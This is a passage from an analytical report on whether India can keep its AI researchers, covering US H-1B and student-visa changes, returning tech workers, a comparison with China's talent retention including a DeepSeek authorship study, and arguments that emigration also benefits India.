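The United States has made it harder for some Indians to move there. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers. The administration says it wants to cut low-paid H-1B jobs, most of which go to Indians, according to Business Standard's *More Indian techies returning from US due to bleak job mkt*.

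In October 2025, the US immigration service issued guidance exempting people already in the country from the fee if they switch to an H-1B from another status. Most Indians who finish an American PhD, as Meera did, can therefore still take a job there without their employer paying it. The exemption doesn't cover an engineer with a doctorate from Bengaluru whom an American company hires from India. The fee could therefore help India keep the researchers it has trained to doctoral level, who are the most expensive for it to lose.

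A large AI company can afford the $100,000 fee for a researcher it badly wants, but a university hiring a postdoctoral researcher often can't. If the fee keeps NeurIPS authors out of the United States, most of those kept out will probably be academics.

Student visas affect the earlier decision of whether to study in the United States. In May 2025 the State Department stopped scheduling new student visa interviews for about three weeks, then resumed them with wider checks of applicants' social media accounts. Students who abandoned plans for an American PhD that year would mostly have published their first papers in 2027 or later.

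If fewer students left for American universities, India would not necessarily gain AI researchers. Some would go to Europe, Canada or Singapore instead, and others would take engineering jobs at home and never publish. In the second case, India's retention rate would rise only if enough of the remaining students found doctoral places in India, and the share of researchers who earned their first degree there could fall further.

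### Technology workers who return

Press reports since mid-2026 describe growing numbers of Indian technology workers returning from the United States. *India's brain drain easing?* (2026), a September report by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, attributes the trend partly to uncertainty about immigration rules and partly to new opportunities at home. Industry experts told CNA that India may struggle to keep these workers because it lags the United States in pay, research funding and cutting-edge work.

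*Trump's H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India* (2026), originally a Straits Times report, describes how visa rules contributed to the return of Deepak, a 44-year-old who moved back in May 2026 after 15 years in the United States. Deepak had lost a job the previous October and soon found another. But H-1B holders who lose their jobs have only 60 days to find a new employer, and Deepak didn't want to face that deadline again. The rule predates Trump's second term, but layoffs and confusion over the new fee made it more frightening.

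The job market in India is a serious obstacle to returning. *Indian workers returning from the US face lower salaries and fewer jobs* (Chowdhury, 2026) cites a survey of returning technology workers that found lower salaries and stiffer competition. Kamal Karanth, co-founder of the recruitment firm Xpheno, told Business Standard that this is "definitely not the best of times" for H-1B workers to come back. Some may still return by choice. *For Indians, Silicon Valley's lure is fading with AI layoffs* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes elite technology workers who now see their future in India.

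Departures for America have probably slowed. In a November 2026 Hindi article on technology professionals giving up on America, Jagran reported that 21,200 people moved there in 2025 and 14,800 so far in 2026. If the second figure runs to the end of October, the full-year total would be about 17,800 at the same pace, a fall of 16%. Jagran added that returns could overtake departures if the trend continues.

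These numbers are very weak evidence about NeurIPS authors. Scaling up the Carnegie China sample gives roughly 700 to 820 Indian-educated authors working anywhere outside India. That is about 5% of the number of technology workers who moved from India to the United States in roughly the first ten months of 2026. All of these authors could stay abroad while returns among technology workers rise sharply. Someone whom several AI companies want to hire also has less reason than most technology workers to fear a 60-day deadline.

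The obstacles CNA describes probably matter more to researchers than to most technology workers. A software engineer may accept a pay cut to live near family, but a scientist who also loses a research budget and colleagues in the same field may have to give up research.

### Which of China's conditions India has

Ma and Yang attribute China's higher retention to jobs at home and American visa limits, but they don't test either explanation. China also has universities that can train researchers to the highest level, and it has spent years recruiting scientists from abroad.

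Research on the AI company DeepSeek shows how much China can do with people trained at home. The Hoover Institution's *Update: DeepSeek AI and the Great Talent Competition* (2026), by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart, traces the careers of the 356 people who wrote the company's seven main papers. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145, or 53.5%, have spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Even if the 85 with unknown affiliations had all worked abroad, the share of all 356 would be 41%.

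Johnston and Zegart also find that 70.3% of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. This is weak evidence about how many Chinese researchers return, because anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company is likely to be in China. Sheehan and Zhuang looked at researchers who were in the United States and found that 87 of 100 were still there six years later. The DeepSeek study is much better evidence that a company can build a leading model with a workforce trained mostly in its home country.

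People with foreign experience still seem to matter at the top. Only ten of the 31 researchers who appear on all seven papers have spent their whole careers in China, a smaller share than in the whole group. The 80 authors with any American affiliation average 4,108 citations, and Johnston and Zegart call them the most accomplished group in the pool.

India shares some of these conditions:

| Condition in China | Position in India by late 2026 |
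|---|---|
| Many AI research jobs at home | Many engineering jobs, few research jobs, some new model builders |
| American visa limits | Yes, mainly on workers hired from abroad |
| Large doctoral programmes in AI | No, although fellowships are growing |
| State recruitment of scientists abroad | Yes, but new and very small |

During his first term, Trump barred some Chinese graduate students from American universities because their institutions in China had links to the military. Indians face no equivalent ban, so the American PhD, the most important route out of India, remains more open to them than to many Chinese students.

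China's Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008, was also far larger. It attracted about 7,000 people from the diaspora, according to *STEM diplomacy special schemes* (2025), a paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. That is nearly 60 times the Indian scheme's minimum of 120. *For India's economic superpower goal, retaining homegrown talent China, US style*, an August 2026 opinion column in the Hindustan Times, cites the plan and its successor, Qiming, as models.

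With its return schemes, India may be copying the less important part of China's approach. Most of China's rise in retention since 2019 came from new researchers who stayed after their first degree. The closest Indian equivalent would be many more funded PhD places with good supervisors, followed by research jobs for the graduates. Return schemes could still supply some of those supervisors, and the call for research chairs requires fellows to teach and mentor doctoral students.

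### The argument that emigration also benefits India

Emigrants can help the country they left by returning with skills, working with colleagues at home, investing there or persuading their employers to invest. The best-known name for this idea, "brain circulation", comes from AnnaLee Saxenian's 2006 work. Modi has made a similar argument since 2014, when he called India's emigrants a "brain deposit" that the country could draw on later. Even Shyam Saran, who counts the departures as a loss in his Business Standard column, wants India to use the expertise of its professionals abroad.

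The strongest evidence that one or two returning scientists can change a whole field is historical. *STEM diplomacy special schemes* names Homi Bhabha and Vikram Sarabhai, who founded India's nuclear and space programmes after studying at Cambridge. Bhabha was in India on holiday when the Second World War began and never went back to his post in England, which suggests that an obstacle abroad may keep scientists at home. However, both men had state support to build large institutions, whereas today's returning AI researchers have been offered five-year fellowships.

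The Observer Research Foundation's *The Indian Returnee Paradox* (2026) argues that the diaspora no longer drives start-up success, although it notes that scholars long expected returning entrepreneurs to outperform those trained locally. If the paper is right, India's own training and funding have become more important to new companies, and a researcher who leaves is less likely to make up for the loss by returning to start a successful firm.

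India has also collaborated little with other countries in AI, with only 16% of its AI papers from 2010 to 2019 having a co-author abroad, the lowest rate among the ten countries that published most. If emigration led to much collaboration, one would expect a higher rate, given how many Indian researchers work at American universities. The figure is old and covers all AI papers, so the rate for recent NeurIPS papers could be higher.

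Investment is harder to trace to individuals. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, took his first degree in India and has committed the company to training 10 million people in AI skills over five years. But Microsoft would have good commercial reasons to do this in such a large market under any chief executive. India receives more than $100 billion a year in money sent home from abroad, but if each of the 700 to 820 NeurIPS authors abroad sent $20,000, their total would be at most about $16 million.

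The best argument for emigration may be that much of the emigrants' research would not have happened in India. Without an American PhD, a machine learning professor at Stanford might have become a software engineer at a bank in Mumbai, and the chance to go abroad may be why some students choose the field. If so, India loses less than the number of emigrants suggests. The argument weakens as conditions in India improve, because each new research post in Bengaluru or Hyderabad makes it more likely that an emigrant could have done similar work at home.
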